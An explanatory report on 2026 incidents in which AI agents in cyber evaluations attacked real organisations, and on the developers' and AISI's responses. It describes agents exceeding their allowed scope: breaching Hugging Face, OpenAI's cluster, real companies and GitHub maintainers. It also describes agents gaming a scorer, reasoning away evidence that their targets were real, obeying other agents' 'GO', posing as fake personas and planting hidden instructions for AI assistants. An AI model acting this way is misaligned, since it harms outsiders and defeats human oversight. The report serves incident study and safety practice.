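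The agents then generated so much traffic that the package service crashed on 4 July. The security team investigated the next day and found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the service. The team revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuild also erased the message board, but the leaders of the response did not yet know how significant the board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board.

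The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. OpenAI's fuller account, published on 26 August, is in some ways worse for the company, because some employees had noticed but what they knew did not reach the people in charge of the July response. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) focuses on these missed signals.

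Restarting the tests was probably a more serious mistake than letting one continue in June. In June, the staff on call had to interpret an odd pattern of network activity. By 6 July, the company had evidence that agents under test had taken over part of its infrastructure, yet it repaired the known flaw and let the same kind of agent use the same kind of service again. The repair was not enough because there was at least one other flaw.

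### From the message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents that couldn't solve their tasks began asking for help on the new board. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the work by giving out assignments. Others specialised in searching for passwords, testing weaknesses or passing on what they had found.

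On 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The application was running a related hacking test, and the agents later used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents.

The break-in started early on Saturday, 11 July, when an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential information, including credentials. That afternoon, agents ran their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from one such foothold to administrative access across multiple groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

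The agents did this by trial and error. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A human intruder might have given up or drawn attention after a few hundred failures, but the agents could try many routes at once and quickly replace any that failed.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, since no agent had mentioned an upcoming deadline. The attack had therefore already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

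### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. In fact, the model's developer had switched off the safeguards itself.

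Safeguards had also hindered Hugging Face's own investigators. Forlini reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of their work. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such safeguards, but advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research network. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had found the same outside account in its own investigation.

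OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the event a "significant security incident". The company's post that day said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days and public knowledge for three. OpenAI's later report acknowledges that the agents' actions against OpenAI itself triggered the alert. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link them to the attack.

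### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging system. They changed one private repository and proposed a further change to its code, but nobody merged it into the live software.

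Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents took a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Most of the private data described in OpenAI's report came from AI tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. When it reported this on 16 July, it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. The company rebuilt the affected machines, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

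OpenAI said in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different service. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information in the other two. OpenAI had found no evidence of wider harm to the four providers. Reports of four other compromised services can mislead, because entering one customer's account is a much smaller breach than taking over the service.

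Early coverage said that the agents had accessed Modal's systems, but Hugging Face then corrected its own account to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". The agents had accessed a Modal customer's open application. OpenAI's August report describes that application and an account at an unnamed storage provider in detail. These are probably the relay and the data store in the July update, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

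The agents also breached OpenAI's own systems. According to Sabin, they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters on 19 July and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This part of the breach also involved a third model, from the same family as the then unreleased Astra. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data or its products.

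### What the agents were trying to do

The companies' logs establish most of the facts about servers and files. It is harder to know why the agents acted as they did, and the explanation changed over the summer.

In July OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method.

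The agents' behaviour supports this second explanation. Many continued for days after they had the correct flag, which would be strange if they only wanted answers. OpenAI's August review accepts that concern about the scorer kept many agents going, although it still calls the search for solutions a main cause of the incident. It adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how agents obtained the flag. An agent could have submitted the flag on the first evening and received full marks, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

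Difficult tasks clearly played a part. For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended weakness. Both figures could be right, because a scorer that ignores the method would also count flags that agents obtained in other ways.

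Most of the evidence about motive comes from the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This text is informative but may not reveal everything that influences a model's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. They warned that it had made mistakes and might have described the agents too charitably or even lied, though they found no case of lying.

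Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He pointed out that whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it requested only a simulation. This is good evidence that the agent did not intend to destroy anything, but the agents still stole credentials and private data.

Forlini suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Transcripts that came out a month later contradict this for at least some agents. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then went ahead. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Because the same models behaved differently under almost the same conditions, it is hard to predict from a handful of tests what thousands of agents will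 do.

### Whether anyone told them to attack

OpenAI says no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' instructions, and their findings support this claim. The agents had received ordinary ExploitGym tasks, which told them to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. There is no sign that a person chose Hugging Face as a target.

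The claim that no human instructed the attack on Hugging Face is well supported, but people were still responsible for much of what happened. They told the agents to hack, removed the usual safeguards, gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and let the June test continue after an alarm.

The agents received instructions from each other. In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged this unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the message board.

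Training may also have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI found that an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software had broken into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which makes such behaviour more likely in future. Probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training is therefore a credible cause, but OpenAI only examined the records afterwards. It has not reported training a comparable model without those rewards to see whether it would have behaved better.

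OpenAI ran one experiment on the missing safeguards. It built a test to measure how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, then added the harness and standing instructions from its public products. In preliminary results, these additions could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Even with them, a few agents might still attack in a test as large as July's, where one agent was enough to start the message board.

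### OpenAI's August review and the changes it announced

OpenAI published its review on 26 August as a technical report and a blog post summarising it. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says that they "should have", which amounts to OpenAI admitting a failure. Most of the public evidence supports the blog post's wording, since staff had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access more than a month before the breach.

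The review also says that OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitors since the incident, knowing its details, so they may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

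Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued by default. The company is also writing clearer rules on who must hear about a warning and who can approve a restart.

Other changes concern the tests themselves:

- High-risk agents have to run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, behind two independent layers of network controls. They get no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that provides stored copies of web content for specific tasks. This is stricter than the July arrangement but falls short of an air gap.
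- OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- New training is meant to reward models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

OpenAI also withdrew the research model, locked away its weights and paused some training. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming. These measures were a real setback for the company, but several of the promised tools, including one for shutting down tests across the whole company, were still in development.

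Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation formally covered the period from 26 June, but nearly all of the data came from that week in July. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, though it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. Their remit did not include the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's technical findings, but it was a paid adviser on the response, not an independent investigator.

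The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the review, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. OpenAI has not explained what the team that spotted the message board in May did with the information, but those records could show it.

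## Breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face on 21 July, three other developers confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic has reported four such incidents, Google three and Meta one. All eight happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several large developers. In each case the model already had internet access, which the developer says was unintended, so it did not need to break out of the test environment.

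### Anthropic's review of its past tests

On 23 July Anthropic began searching its cyber evaluation records for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

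The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in which the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but still had their safety training. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew they were. The instructions didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag, and they included no rule against accessing other people's systems.

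Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one run in 23,500. The rate among runs that actually had an open connection is probably higher. Breaches this rare are hard to find by spot checks. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of these transcripts at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The company later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

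### What the Claude models reached

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but Claude did not stop. In two of them, the reasoning included an argument that the real company must be part of the exercise.

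In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

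Anthropic counts this as a breach of one organisation, which leaves out the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the code, some of which may also have been automated scanners. The July incidents therefore probably affected more outsiders than the three organisations in Anthropic's headline figure.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. It also tried several ways to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, all of which failed. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by this stage that the registry was real.

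The last of the three incidents involved an unreleased research model. When it couldn't reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others online and broke into one company's public-facing application. It later noticed that the application had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped. Anthropic praised the decision but said the model had gone too far before stopping.

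By 30 July Anthropic had spoken to two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PBS reported that Anthropic did not name any of the three. Withholding the names is a reasonable way to protect the victims, but it means outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's description of the harm. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident and to give METR, the evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's agents, access to all the transcripts.

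### A fourth incident, from January

While preparing those transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found others that the July search had missed, from runs with internet access. One of these runs contained another breach, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, three months before the case Anthropic had believed to be the earliest. The company disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

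OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), which summarises an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that the model gained administrator access to an outside party's system, changed settings and read personal information. That sounds at least as intrusive as the Opus 4.7 incident, which Anthropic had described in July as the most serious in its impact. But this behaviour worried the company less, because the model seems to have treated its actions as authorised by the test. Anthropic was most concerned by the recklessness of Mythos 5, according to the SecurityWeek article.

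Anthropic had used AI agents for the July search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

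Infosecurity Magazine reported that the search found no additional cases, but Anthropic's wording does not rule out milder incidents. The search also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude. It did find all four cases that the company already knew about, which is some evidence that it worked.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were offline, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that the models had left the simulation. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

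This defence is fair for the research model, which stopped when it found good evidence that its target was real. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company's systems in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 falls in between, because it wrongly believed its target was not real, but only after explaining away good evidence that it was.

Anthropic moved towards this more critical view a month later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The post also covered an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which may have contributed to the change of tone. Anthropic had in effect accepted both explanations the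 scientists would give in October, poor containment and poor alignment.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed, because some training tasks accidentally reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. It then put the model in simulated scenarios, where another language model imitated the results of every action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

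The comparison is stronger evidence than OpenAI's review of its training records, because Anthropic changed the training and observed the effect. It shows that rewarding cheating can make a model much more willing to attack outsiders. It can't show that such rewards caused the real breaches, because Anthropic had already tried to remove environments that reward cheating from the training of the models involved. Anthropic says only that its failure to remove all of them may have contributed.

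### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Although it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy in the spring, it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside companies.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor for its internal tests that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the monitor detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and suspended some training for several weeks.

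Any organisation that tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced safeguards is now asked to follow a set of rules:

- Tests run without internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the computers that run the model, and testers check the arrangement before every evaluation.
- Testers have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision.
- They confirm that the exercise can be solved.
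- The instructions state which systems the model may touch, and they give orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

The rule about solvable exercises matters because Opus 4.7 and the research model both went after real companies when they couldn't reach their simulated targets. OpenAI's agents had also started probing for internet access after receiving an impossible task.

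The default is looser than an air gap because the test environment keeps one connection to the outside. Anthropic will also consider internet access for a particular evaluation if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area. Outside evaluations have resumed under these rules, which Anthropic says it follows internally too.

### Meta's disclosure

Meta's statement is much shorter than Anthropic's. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cyber evaluation. A configuration error by Irregular had given the model unintended internet access. Meta said the model had exploited a weakness in "a third-party service", much as other developers' models had, and that it was investigating.

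Other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) credited The Information with breaking the story and confirmed it with Meta, so Meta may have spoken publicly only because reporters already had the story.

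If the report of changes is right, Meta's model did more than view the company's systems. Altered systems can fail later or contain new weaknesses, and the owner has to find and reverse every change. The extent of the changes, the date of the breach, the kind of company affected and the model's reasoning do not seem to be public. It's also unclear what Meta has changed in its own testing. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the Meta case was closer to Opus 4.7's persistence or to a model mistaking real systems for a simulation.

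### Google's disclosure

Google's incidents took place in May, and the company confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. As in one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini entered the systems of three real companies.

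Google's case seems to have caused less harm than the other developers' cases. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems it entered, and considers human error the likely cause. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Google doesn't appear to have published transcripts that would let outsiders check this.

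Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had not thought the incidents required public disclosure. The public learned of them about seven weeks after Google did. By comparison, Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after identifying them.

Google had some reasons for staying quiet, since its security team had contacted the affected companies, the model reportedly took nothing, and Irregular was already fixing the fault. But by August, developers, governments and journalists were trying to work out how common such breaches were, and Google's silence made them look rarer than they were. The scientists' reporting rule would have covered all three incidents, regardless of how little harm they caused.

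Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side several weeks before the September disclosure. Neither statement describes the changes in detail, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's rules.

### How the incidents compare

The eight incidents are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than their number suggests, because they largely trace back to one supplier, Irregular, which told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as those at other developers. The number of victims is also uncertain, because Anthropic and Google both described a fictional company with a real company's name. If Irregular gave both developers the same exercise, the two disclosures could include the same victim. But at least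 three large developers relied on Irregular's environments for months without noticing that they were open to the internet, so the fault lies with each developer's checks as well as with Irregular.

Anthropic, Meta, and either Google or its tester say that the internet access was unintended. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that evaluations of this kind typically had internet access. Irregular may have built some environments to be online while its customers believed they were closed, which would fit Anthropic's mention of a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Either way, a test before the first run could have revealed the connection.

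The models' behaviour varied more than the causes of their access. Opus 4.7 identified that it had reached a real company but continued, while Mythos 5 reached the right conclusion and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Anthropic's research model and Gemini stopped, but only after breaking in. Stopping at that point can limit the damage, but the victim still has to investigate an intrusion.

In July Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because only the newest of its three models stopped. The January incident makes this less convincing, since Anthropic found that model's behaviour less worrying than that of Mythos 5, even though it was older than any of the three. With so few incidents, and a different exercise in most of them, it is too early to see a trend in either direction.

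There is no public sign that any of the victims noticed the breaches first. PyPI automatically removed the malicious package, but this did not lead anyone back to Anthropic. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. Scale may explain the difference, since hundreds of agents took part in that attack, whereas each of the six runs Anthropic disclosed in July was much smaller and easier for a busy company to overlook.

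The order of events suggests that most of these victims learned of the breaches only because of OpenAI's disclosure. That disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before then. Irregular warned the other developers in the same week or soon after. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the January breach and the others might still be unnoticed in the test records.

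### The attempt on Library and Archives Canada

On 30 September the AI research organisation Transluce published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026). In the public records of a Portuguese web archive, they found 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, the federal agency that keeps the country's historical records. Most of the requests, which dated from 28 May and 9 June, were ordinary searches, but 13 were rudimentary hacking attempts, all of which appear to have failed.

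Nobody has established who ran the agents. Cable and colleagues found that the activity resembled other episodes from the same period that they attribute to OpenAI, but they did not confidently attribute this one to OpenAI. The subtitle of Nichols's *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) called the attempts "OpenAI-style", which readers could easily mistake for a firm accusation. Canada said there was no indication that its systems had been compromised, according to *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

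The agents seem to have been working on a harmless research question rather than a hacking exercise, because their requests concerned Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. A similar case in the United States supports this interpretation. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website, including one failed hacking attempt. The data there matched a question in a public test of web research: which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying? The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

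Cable and colleagues could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they could only infer the purpose of the Canadian requests. They found no evidence in these records that agents obtained non-public information, so the attempts did far less harm than the breaches in Irregular's tests. But if the agents were answering a research question, they tried to hack a government website when nobody had asked them to hack anything. In that case, rules that apply only to cyber evaluations would not have covered them.

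## The UK AI Security Institute's testing incident and its new rules

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Irregular's test environments were online by mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access to attack and deceive strangers. AISI disclosed this on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That suspicion doesn't fit AISI very well, since it has no models to sell and had to admit its own failure.

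OpenAI published a statement on the same day because one of its models had taken part. It also disclosed that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's misconfigured tests.

### Why the agents were online

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It asked the agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. It gave them open internet access, to match a human attacker's conditions, and switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI, both choices had been common practice in frontier AI evaluations.

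The instructions limited which networks the agents could attack but included no rules for using the internet. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such rules. It had considered the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI had good reasons to revisit it that week. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 21 July post in which the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the same day. AISI still started its evaluation on 25 July with an open connection and without a monitor built to watch the agents as they worked.

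### What the agents did to real people

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. It found an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and seems to have mistaken it for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code and created fake identities to press one of the project's two maintainers to accept it. It also emailed both maintainers under invented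 names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages.

SC Media identified the project as myNetwork and reported that Sinan Can Demir, 24, warned its maintainer about the malware. The agent publicly denied the accusation and used a second account to support its denial. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced part of AISI's technical report, which includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. According to the summary, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the support would look independent.

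The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. If the maintainer had been tired or more trusting, the malicious code could have reached the project's users.

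Agents in separate runs also helped each other. One left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had used a package service as a message board. Since some agents built on the work of others, the ten runs are not independent, and Mythos 5's rate of 21% is only a rough guide to how it would behave in another test.

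### How the institute found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network people often use to hide where their internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

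Staff then reviewed all the runs, using automated scans and expert reading. They worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 3 August, the day before publication.

AISI handled the alert well, but the alert came late. AISI wrote truthfully that it had identified the behaviour through its own procedures, but general network monitoring caught it after the fact. The timeline of the most serious run covers 34.5 hours. During the run Demir, a stranger on GitHub, raised the alarm publicly and the agent argued with him, so he probably recognised the attack before AISI did.

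### Why the missing instruction was not the whole problem

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. The risk was foreseeable by late July. But internet access and the lack of classifiers can't fully explain the behaviour, because five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in the same evaluation.

Faulty task instructions partly explain the incident. In some runs, they led the agent to conclude it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Impossible or broken tasks also preceded several of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

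In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of AISI's further investigation. The researchers recreated the situation just before the attack in a simulation without internet access, where another program made up realistic responses to the model's commands. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

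After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A clear rule would therefore probably have helped a lot, since the model held back in the other 22 samples, but AISI could not have relied on it. There were few samples, and Järviniemi and colleagues pointed out that testers would normally put such a rule in the model's main instructions rather than in a summary. A model might obey it more reliably there.

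The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the exception. The researchers think it may have done better partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real work.

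### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this work as a first phase.

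The first change is that AISI staff must now justify open internet access for each evaluation, whereas it used to be standard in cyber tests. AISI is also adding more precise network controls to its cyber ranges to limit what agents can reach while keeping tests realistic. The justification rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a connection, as the scientists' proposed air-gap default would, but AISI's approach still allows partial connections as a normal part of testing.

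The protection the controls give depends on their details. GitHub, where the worst attack took place, is also a common source of software tools. A filter that let agents download from GitHub but not post to it would have stopped the malicious code change and the fake endorsements, while a simpler filter that allowed all traffic to the site would have stopped neither.

The second change is real-time monitoring, meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions. Even a fairly slow monitor could make a big difference in an attack that lasts more than a day. But monitors are often AI models that read another model's reasoning, and if that model has convinced itself that its targets are simulated, its reasoning may not look suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that an Anthropic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's incident for this reason.

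On 2 December 2026, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. It is therefore safer to use monitoring as a second barrier behind the network controls than as a reason to relax them.

The third change is to how evaluations are designed. Testers should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and should limit in advance what it could do. They also have to check that the task is correctly specified and that the intended route works, much as Anthropic now asks of outside testers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says more generally that test environments have to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

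### What AISI resumed and what remained

AISI had resumed "most evaluation activity" by 1 October, about two months after the incident. Its researchers later wrote that they were still expanding the security work. In August, the institute had begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. When AISI published its alignment investigation, it was still sharing transcripts with METR, which was to carry out an independent review of the incident.

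By December at the latest, AISI had resumed difficult hacking tests. That month it published the Zero Energy results, which again came from models without their cyber safeguards. Its remedy therefore keeps the most dangerous versions of the models in use and relies on the test environment to contain them.

Some tests can run in simulation, without any connection to real targets. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But a simulation is useful only if the model treats it as real, and Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often. As models get better at recognising simulations, testers who want realistic behaviour will have a stronger reason to ask for a real connection, and AISI will have to decide how often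 to grant one.

### Australia's guidance for testers

On 12 November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security. The guidance is for organisations that test AI models' hacking abilities or plan to use the models in cyber defence. It focuses on higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. AISI's July evaluation would have matched this description almost exactly.

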